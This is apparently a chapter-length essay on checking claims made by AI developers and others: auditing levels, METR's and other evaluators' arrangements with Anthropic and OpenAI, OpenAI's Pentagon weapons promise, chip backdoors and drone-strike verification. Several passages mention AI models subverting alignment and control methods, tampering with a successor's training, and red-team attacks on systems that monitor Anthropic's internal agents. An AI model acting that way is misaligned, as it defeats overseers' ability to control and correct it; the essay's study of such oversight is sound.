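In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was infeasible, but guessed that large investments might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

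Only level 4 is meant to rule out material deception by the company. Level 3 auditors should catch most concealment, but the authors concede that someone who expects the company to cheat at every chance would still not rely on them when the stakes are very high. Volkswagen's diesel cars would probably have passed at level 1, because they passed the standard test and the engineering documents hid the purpose of the cheating routine. Level 2 auditors might have found the routine, but they would have started by assuming that Volkswagen wasn't trying to fool them.

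After reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, said that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

An audit can also be accurate about one system but mislead readers about the company. A developer runs many models at once, including unreleased versions, models tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that covers only the most visible or best-behaved of these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related case against testing only the finished model, because a model in internal use could, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are all testing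 organisations, and several people who wrote the four-level scheme work at one of the three. They therefore have an interest in deeper audits, but the scheme is still useful because it requires auditors to list what they took on trust.

### Repeating the developer's tests or using different ones

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing its claims by other methods. To confirm an assessment, an auditor checks that the developer ran the tests it described and that the results support its conclusion. This catches mistakes and cherry-picked results, but it has the same weaknesses as the developer's method. Volkswagen's cars, for example, would have passed again if someone had repeated the laboratory tests, and it took road tests to reveal their excess emissions.

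Using a different method has a drawback too. When the results disagree, the developer can blame the method, and may be right.

METR did both jobs at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November 2026. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's numbers that the factor was 1.97 by one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

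METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, which nobody could have discovered without the private version.

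METR made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and contain Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading Anthropic's description of those systems might not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

### What happens when the company pays

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence of how this conflict of interest affects audits comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues.

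The law required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute, and each factory hired its own auditor. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers remeasure some of the chimneys the auditors had measured. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

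Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

For particulates, 93 out of every 100 factories got a clean report, but only 41 deserved one. If auditors never wrongly accused a clean factory, 52 of those 93 reports were false, and a clean report was correct only 44 per cent of the time. Cutting the false reports by 80 per cent would leave about 10, and a clean report would then be correct 41 times out of 51, or 80 per cent of the time.

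Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors. But because the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

Some AI evaluators now work without payment from the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free tokens for using their models. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its current work there either. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which auditors at level 1 need only make standard disclosures of their conflicts of interest, but from level 3 upwards someone other than the audited company must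 pay.

The other two changes in Gujarat have no real counterpart in AI auditing yet. AI companies still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat part of the work. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to come back.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent even though it takes no fee. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR might have to withdraw under the same rules.

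Gyges's criticism of the ties is fair, and METR's disclosure doesn't remove them. But two months after Gyges wrote, METR published a view of Anthropic's warning threshold that Anthropic can't have welcomed. An evaluator that only wanted to protect its friends could easily have agreed that the risk was low and stopped there. This is decent evidence that METR will disagree in public, though readers can't tell whether it was gentler on matters that weren't made public.

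Goodfire, which analyses the internals of AI models, is harder to count as an auditor. It is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 for what it calls embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't mainly meant to help outsiders check OpenAI's claims.

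### The evaluators' agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators who have expertise, hold no equity in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally. The post also says that Anthropic has started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and it names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses, so readers of any Accenture report should look for an explanation of how the evaluators are separated from that business.

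According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have equipment and workspace from Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto the publication of their conclusions.

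Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. That is the biggest weakness of a voluntary agreement. If an evaluation ends early, the evaluator should at least be free to say so and to say who ended it.

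OpenAI's agreements give less access. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz accepts that it may satisfy companies' looser promise, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent evaluators.

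The evaluators' own descriptions support his point. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff have access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, to some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and to many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Without that list, readers couldn't tell whether the inspection was thorough or limited to what OpenAI chose to show.

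Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing results about such models, which could hide a serious problem. Apollo Research thinks some of the most severe risks may arise from companies' internal use of AI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. That helps if the committee acts on the findings, but the public won't see them in full. Brundage and colleagues suggest also sending full reports to regulators in some cases, which would let someone outside the company read them.

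Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that they are investigating whether models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. The assessment tests specific claims, such as that models haven't attempted this during internal use. Each claim rules out an event that Apollo can look for in the records.

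The terms Mowshowitz quotes include an unusual restriction on interviews. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This stops auditors from reporting an offhand remark as a finding. But auditors interview staff partly to hear about problems that nobody wrote down, and those are the hardest to establish any other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

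Control over an assessment's scope can be split, as in METR's planned work at OpenAI. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It sets its own priorities and designs its own searches within that run, but it can't choose to examine a different one. Readers can rely on such a report for the run it covers, provided OpenAI supplied the records from the whole run, but they should not assume that other runs are similar.

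*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. These would cover how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The six-week assessment at OpenAI is well short of this, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader one in early 2027.

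### What confidentiality can and can't justify

Companies reply that they couldn't give evaluators any access without confidentiality. Anthropic explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and publish "reasoned conclusions" instead of the information itself.

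The worry about leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key that let them use public AI models at its expense, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Its precautions include six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

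GovAI points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, so the alternative to a redacted report has usually been no inside view at all. A redacted report from an auditor who saw the internal records is better than that, if readers can tell how much the redactions matter.

Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may not ask for something to be removed just because it is unfavourable. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR reveal that Anthropic has made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The note in METR's later report on Anthropic is much less reassuring, a difference readers would miss if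 they checked only whether each report contained redactions.

Confidentiality doesn't justify hiding that a disagreement exists. Companies may reasonably see a draft and correct factual errors, but readers should be able to see whether the conclusion changed as a result. METR (2026) handled this well in May, when it published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix describing the differences between the two.

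### A checklist, applied to METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good report to practise on, because METR had unusually deep access and is open about the limits of what it could publish. The last column of the table also draws on *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny.

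| What to find in the report | Reason for doubt | METR's report on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The version or activity examined | The company quotes the result for a different product | The pace of Anthropic's AI development in October 2026, not the safety of any one model |
| The dates of the work | A long gap before publication | 12 August to 29 October; published 5 November |
| Access given and refused | The auditor doesn't list refusals | About fifteen staff interviews; internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use |
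| The tests run | The auditor only read the company's results | METR analysed the growth of benchmark scores and tried other ways of doing the analysis |
| Redactions | Nobody explains whether they affect the conclusion | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| The conclusion, with its uncertainty | The company's summary is firmer than the auditor's | Progress on well-specified tasks is likely about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
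| An expiry date, or changes that would end the conclusion's validity | The company still quotes it after a major change | The title ties the estimate to October 2026 |

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the job for eleven weeks. In length and access, the work is closest to level 2, although METR examined one question rather than Anthropic's safety practices as a whole. It therefore went deeper than the level 1 work that Brundage and colleagues had called the peak of current practice in January, but it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by Anthropic.

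The redactions are the biggest problem. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible for data on how quickly it is improving its models. METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that depends on it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have read it differently, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for most of the best evidence.

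The benchmark scores are firmer evidence. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. All these central estimates are above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is good, but it isn't enough to establish whether the pace has doubled.

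METR's estimate of "about twice as fast" does not refute Anthropic's August claim that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR estimated the total acceleration in October, from all causes. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it and called that guess substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the true total is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. The pace of improvement in models is also not quite the same as the speed of research.

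METR's October estimate therefore neither confirms nor refutes the August claim. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is the document to consult, because it covers the models Anthropic had in July. Neither document can show whether AI is more than doubling the pace of Anthropic's research in December.

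## Claims about systems that outsiders may not inspect

Anthropic kept much of its evidence from the public, but METR could read it. Companies also claim that some other systems stay within limits, even though no outsider can read the evidence. Armed forces keep their software secret, and a chipmaker is unlikely to give its designs to a rival of its own government.

### OpenAI's promise about autonomous weapons

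In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out because the department refused to prohibit domestic spying and autonomous weapons in Anthropic's contract. On 27 February the department moved to blacklist the company, and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal for the military's classified networks.

The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI answered "No" to the question of whether the military could use its models to power autonomous weapons, and added, "we are confident that this cannot happen." It gave several reasons, which depend on different kinds of enforcement.

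| Safeguard | What OpenAI said | What enforces it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment (technical) | The models run in data centres and not on "edge" devices, such as a drone's own computer | An absent part: the weapon carries no copy of the model | A record of every machine that holds the weights |
| Safety stack (technical) | OpenAI keeps its models' safety training and runs classifiers, programs that screen how people use them | Learned behaviour and trained filters | Tests of the classified version, and its logs |
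| Cleared staff | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay "in the loop" | People following rules | Their instructions, and records of what they stopped |
| Contract | The military will not use the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | A written promise | The full contract |
| Existing law and policy | The department already has rules on autonomous weapons | The government, policing itself | The rules, and records of how commanders apply them |

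OpenAI wrote that this set-up "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is useful because OpenAI could check for itself instead of relying on the Pentagon's word, but everyone else would have to trust OpenAI's account.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI can see. Suppose someone asks a model to rank 12 vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers. The request looks the same whether an analyst will study the answer or a program will send the first vehicle's position straight to a drone. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source who told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack.

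Anthropic's experience suggests that developers may not know how the military uses their tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he didn't know. OpenAI may see more than Anthropic did, because the military reached Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven system. But even if OpenAI saw every request, it could not tell from them what happened to the answers.

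### Whether the weapon has to carry the model

OpenAI argued that a cloud deployment couldn't power fully autonomous weapons because powering them "would require edge deployment". The reasoning is that such a weapon has to react at once and keep working if the enemy jams its radio link.

Keeping a large model in a data centre may prevent it from steering a drone, but not from choosing the drone's target. If the model takes five seconds to answer, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in the meantime, so the model can't steer it around a tree. Choosing a target, however, may need only one answer every few minutes. OpenAI's model could stay in the data centre, pick a vehicle from surveillance pictures and send its position to the drone, where a small program would handle the flying and the final approach. No human would have to take part.

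The necessary parts exist. Transformer describes drones, similar to those already used in Ukraine, that often run a small vision program on a cheap onboard computer and do the rest of their processing in the cloud. One of the most advanced, the Bumblebee, can complete an attack by itself after a human selects the target. Anthropic rejected the distinction between cloud and edge for this reason, according to reporting by The Atlantic that Transformer cites.

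Cloud-only deployment does have a safety benefit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that cloud networks could run automated decision-making, but that people can more easily cut such a system off if something goes wrong. The safeguard therefore supports the claim that no weapon can keep using OpenAI's model after losing its connection, but not the broader claim that the model "cannot power autonomous weapons".

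### What the published contract terms prohibit

OpenAI's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The clause it published is weaker because it applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* found no statute that deals specifically with autonomous weapons, only Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09. That directive bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. Altman said that the Pentagon already reflected OpenAI's principles "in law and policy" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, 2026). He meant this as reassurance, but it also suggests that the contract may add little to rules the Pentagon can rewrite.

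OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limit. Howard and Versweyveld dispute this in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026). They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which contracts required savings banks to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations, and the Supreme Court took this to include later ones.

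The case law Howard and Versweyveld cite is less decisive than it looks. Much of it concerns whether a contract can stop a government from tightening the law, whereas the concern here is that the department will loosen its own policy. A customer can promise to keep following an older, stricter standard, but they are right that the published text contains no such promise. It cites the 2023 directive by date, but only in a sentence about testing weapons before use.

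The Pentagon might also face few consequences for breaking the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement, but Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that termination would come after the forbidden use, and that in ordinary federal contracts a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. She thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection, since it could block a forbidden use before it happened. But a January memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman asks which side would win if OpenAI's filters blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful, and the published terms don't settle it.

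On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The published additions do not change the weapons clause. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*) that OpenAI could clear up the confusion only by releasing the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote to one critic that she wasn't "obligated to share contract language with you". Some critics have interests of their own. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who doubted OpenAI's account, co-founded a political group that takes money from Anthropic, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

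### What OpenAI and the contract files disclosed later

On 8 July OpenAI published a set of national security principles. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026) repeats that the company's contract bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and calls this consistent with the new principles.

The principles themselves are looser. OpenAI writes that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but that people must make informed decisions about the conditions under which the system acts, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. Suppose a commander tells a swarm of drones to destroy any tank inside a ten-kilometre square for the next two hours, and the drones then find and attack tanks by themselves. The Pentagon's directive would class these drones as autonomous weapons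 because they select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. OpenAI's principles call for heightened scrutiny of such a system but don't rule it out.

An outsider who wants to test OpenAI's claim therefore has to ask whether it rules out a model directing any weapon that selects its own targets, or only doing so without human-set limits. An attack within human-set limits would violate the claim only under the first reading.

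In September The Intercept published more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which could explain who checks the red lines, but the government blacked out the whole section. None of the documents released from Google's or xAI's agreements contains such a section.

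Another document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would conflict with OpenAI's account of its safety stack. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. That is plausible, since departments often ask for more than they get. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, so even a reader with the files can't tell which text is in force.

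OpenAI's promise also covers only OpenAI's models. An analysis from Fudan University notes that by May the department had authorised eight companies for its classified networks, which weakens any one company's ability to enforce its own rules. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still raised the question of which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to write safeguards for.

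### Nvidia's chips in a rival's laboratory

China's internet regulator had much better access to the product it suspected. In the summer of 2025 it summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The regulator was relying on these unnamed experts, not on a test of its own.

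Nvidia's security chief, David Reber Jr., responded in early August (MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025)). He wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". That is both a factual claim about every chip Nvidia has sold and a statement of policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, he published the post in English and Chinese and used it to urge American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips.

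A government can buy Nvidia's H20 chips and destroy as many as it wants in testing, so some checks are easy. A satellite-positioning receiver needs an antenna, which an inspector can look for on the circuit board. Engineers can run the chip for months on an isolated network and record everything it tries to send. If the chip reports its location or shuts down in response to an outside signal, Nvidia's claim is false.

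Finding nothing would prove much less. A hidden switch might activate only when one particular 128-bit number appears in the data. Trying all 2¹²⁸ such numbers at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, so the engineers would have to find the switch by studying the circuits, and an H20 has tens of billions of transistors.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips, all much simpler than Nvidia's H20, with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with design files deliberately altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences, and the three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features. Chinese inspectors would have a harder task, because the H20's features are smaller still and they don't have Nvidia's design files. Without the files, an inspector has to work out what each circuit is for before judging whether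 it belongs there.

Inspectors can also try to extract and reverse-engineer the chip's firmware, but Nvidia can then issue a new version. An owner could refuse updates but would then miss security fixes. For the most sensitive uses, it may be safer to assume that a switch exists and keep the chips on a network that no outside signal can reach. This would block remote commands, but a timer or the owner's own data could still trigger a switch.

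### Proving where a chip is

Washington wants tracking to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that a US lawmaker proposed making location verification compulsory a couple of months before Nvidia's denial. Supporters included Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. China's regulator may have had remarks like this in mind. A chip that could support tracking doesn't necessarily track anyone, but a worried customer can't easily tell whether it does.

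In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install. This is consistent with the August statement, in which Reber objected to controls that act without the user's knowledge and consent.

The software estimates location from the time a chip takes to answer a message from a server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives *t* milliseconds after the server asked, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip is at most

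300 × *t*/2 = 150*t* kilometres away.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets an answer from them in 5 milliseconds. The chips must then be within 750 kilometres of the server. They can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light.

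A slow answer doesn't establish where a chip is, since a congested network can delay a message from a nearby chip. The method can therefore confirm an honest company's account, but it can't show that a chip that answers slowly or not at all is in China. Smugglers won't install the software if it is optional. As with remote attestation, anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can also use it to answer from an ordinary computer near the server.

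### Records that a human approved the attack

Armed forces often say that a human controls each use of force, but outsiders can't confirm this by looking at the weapon. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, an autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely operated one, and autonomy might be "just a setting". Uranium enrichment, by contrast, needs rows of centrifuges that inspectors can find.

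In a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. They propose checking individual attacks afterwards instead.

Each time someone fires a remotely operated weapon, the control station would record what the operator saw and did, and when. It would seal the record with a hash. The country would keep the record and send only the hash to an international organisation, which would learn nothing about the attack from it. If the organisation later asked about a particular attack, the country would have to hand over a record that matched the hash.

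Under the scheme, inspectors can test the claim that "a human controls each attack" by looking for a forbidden event, an attack without a valid record of someone ordering it. They would learn most from examining attacks that witnesses had already questioned. Random checks are less efficient. If 10 of a country's 1,000 attacks had no human control and inspectors opened 50 records at random, they would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to open about 260, and no army is likely to reveal that much about how it fights.

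A hash also can't show that the record was true when the country sealed it. A dishonest government could film an actor at a console. It could also leave an attack out of the record and deny responsibility, so inspectors would need wreckage, satellite pictures or witnesses to connect the attack to a country. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, put the number of countries with armed drones at around 40, which makes denial easier.

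A genuine record may show an operator who approves whatever the computer suggests. The timings would help identify such cases. Someone who approves 50 targets in five minutes has spent an average of six seconds on each, and a treaty would have to state whether that counts as control. Records of past attacks also wouldn't stop a country from switching to the autonomous setting when a major war begins.

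In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine inspections of bases and factories, and relying on national intelligence agencies to notice large violations. They think the risk of exposure would then outweigh the uncertain military benefit of cheating, which seems reasonable for a country that cares about its reputation and isn't losing a war.

Diplomats are only starting to develop rules that such records could support. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a slower path to a non-binding agreement,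 and Russia has resisted binding rules.

Even a binding treaty might not provide for inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate are subject to no oversight. Verification by an independent body is the highest of the four levels of oversight it identified.

### Inspectors who can keep secrets

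If the public can't inspect a system, people with security clearances might inspect it on the public's behalf. Britain tried this with Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined Huawei's products and source code for the British authorities. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. A board that included senior British officials oversaw the work.

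In an unclassified 2018 report, the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, partly because the centre couldn't confirm that the source code it examined matched the software running in British networks. In 2019 the board publicly reported serious flaws in Huawei's engineering, which British cyber security officials attributed to poor work and not to interference by the Chinese state. The arrangement produced useful public findings about a distrusted supplier, but it could not show that the equipment contained no backdoor. Nvidia and China could try something similar, but Nvidia would have to let Chinese officials study its most valuable designs, and the US government might forbid that.

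Inspectors general can do this job for a country's own armed forces and agencies. In the United States, they investigate their own departments but have legal protections against interference from the departments' leaders. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, published a review of the FBI's national security letters, which are secret orders for customer records. His staff read 77 case files and found that 17 of them, or 22 per cent, contained possible violations that the FBI had not reported. No outsider could have discovered this, because the files were secret and the companies that received the letters were generally forbidden to talk about them.

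The defense secretary can legally block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general if it touches sensitive operational plans or intelligence, which could easily include an AI system that helps choose targets. Congress must then be told, so there would be a record of the block. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's along with more than a dozen others. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes the military's use of AI as subject to "minimal transparency".

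In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, OpenAI offered to help such officials. It promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits, as well as tools for examining the inputs and outputs behind a government decision. The oversight bodies would control the evidence, and only authorised officials would see it. OpenAI also wrote that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". That is a sensible position for a private company, but it makes February's promise to "independently verify" the red lines harder to rely on.

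Sealed records would let an inspector reach firmer conclusions. Because OpenAI's models run in the cloud, every request passes through servers that could hash it along with the answer. The military could seal its own record of each strike and include the hash of any AI output that contributed to it. A cleared inspector could then pick a strike, find the model's answer, and check whether a named person had reviewed it before the weapon fired, and for how long. If someone had copied the answer by hand into another system, nothing would link the two records, and the inspector would have to interview the people involved.

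## Checking again after updates, repairs and incidents

A check shows how a system behaved when it was tested. Even a correct result can stop being good evidence for a developer's claim once the system or its surroundings change. Suppose a tester has shown with a radar gun that the invented Model B delivery robot stays below 6 km/h. The company might then issue software that lets remote staff lift the speed cap in an emergency. A mechanic might fit wheels that are 10 per cent larger. Because the robot works out its speed by counting wheel turns, it would then travel at 6.6 km/h while recording 6. The company might also send the same robots to a steeper city, where gravity can push them past the cap on the way downhill.

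An outsider can prepare for this by publishing, with the first result, a list of changes that would void it. For the robot, these would include new software in the motor controller, different wheels or brakes, a new route for remote commands, and slopes above 8 per cent. The outsider then has to watch for such changes, for example by reading release notes and recall filings or by occasionally measuring robots on the street. After a change, the outsider repeats the old test, adds one for whatever is new, and publishes the outcome with the date and software version. A repeat that finds nothing wrong is worth publishing too, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the claim passed again or nobody rechecked it.

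Many companies update their software so often that repeating 30,000 trials each time would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to run a short test after every release and a full one after any change on the list. This fails when a change that nobody thought to list turns out to matter, as happened at Waymo.

### How an update sent Waymo's cars past school buses

Waymo programs its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it changed the way the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on past the flashing lights. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

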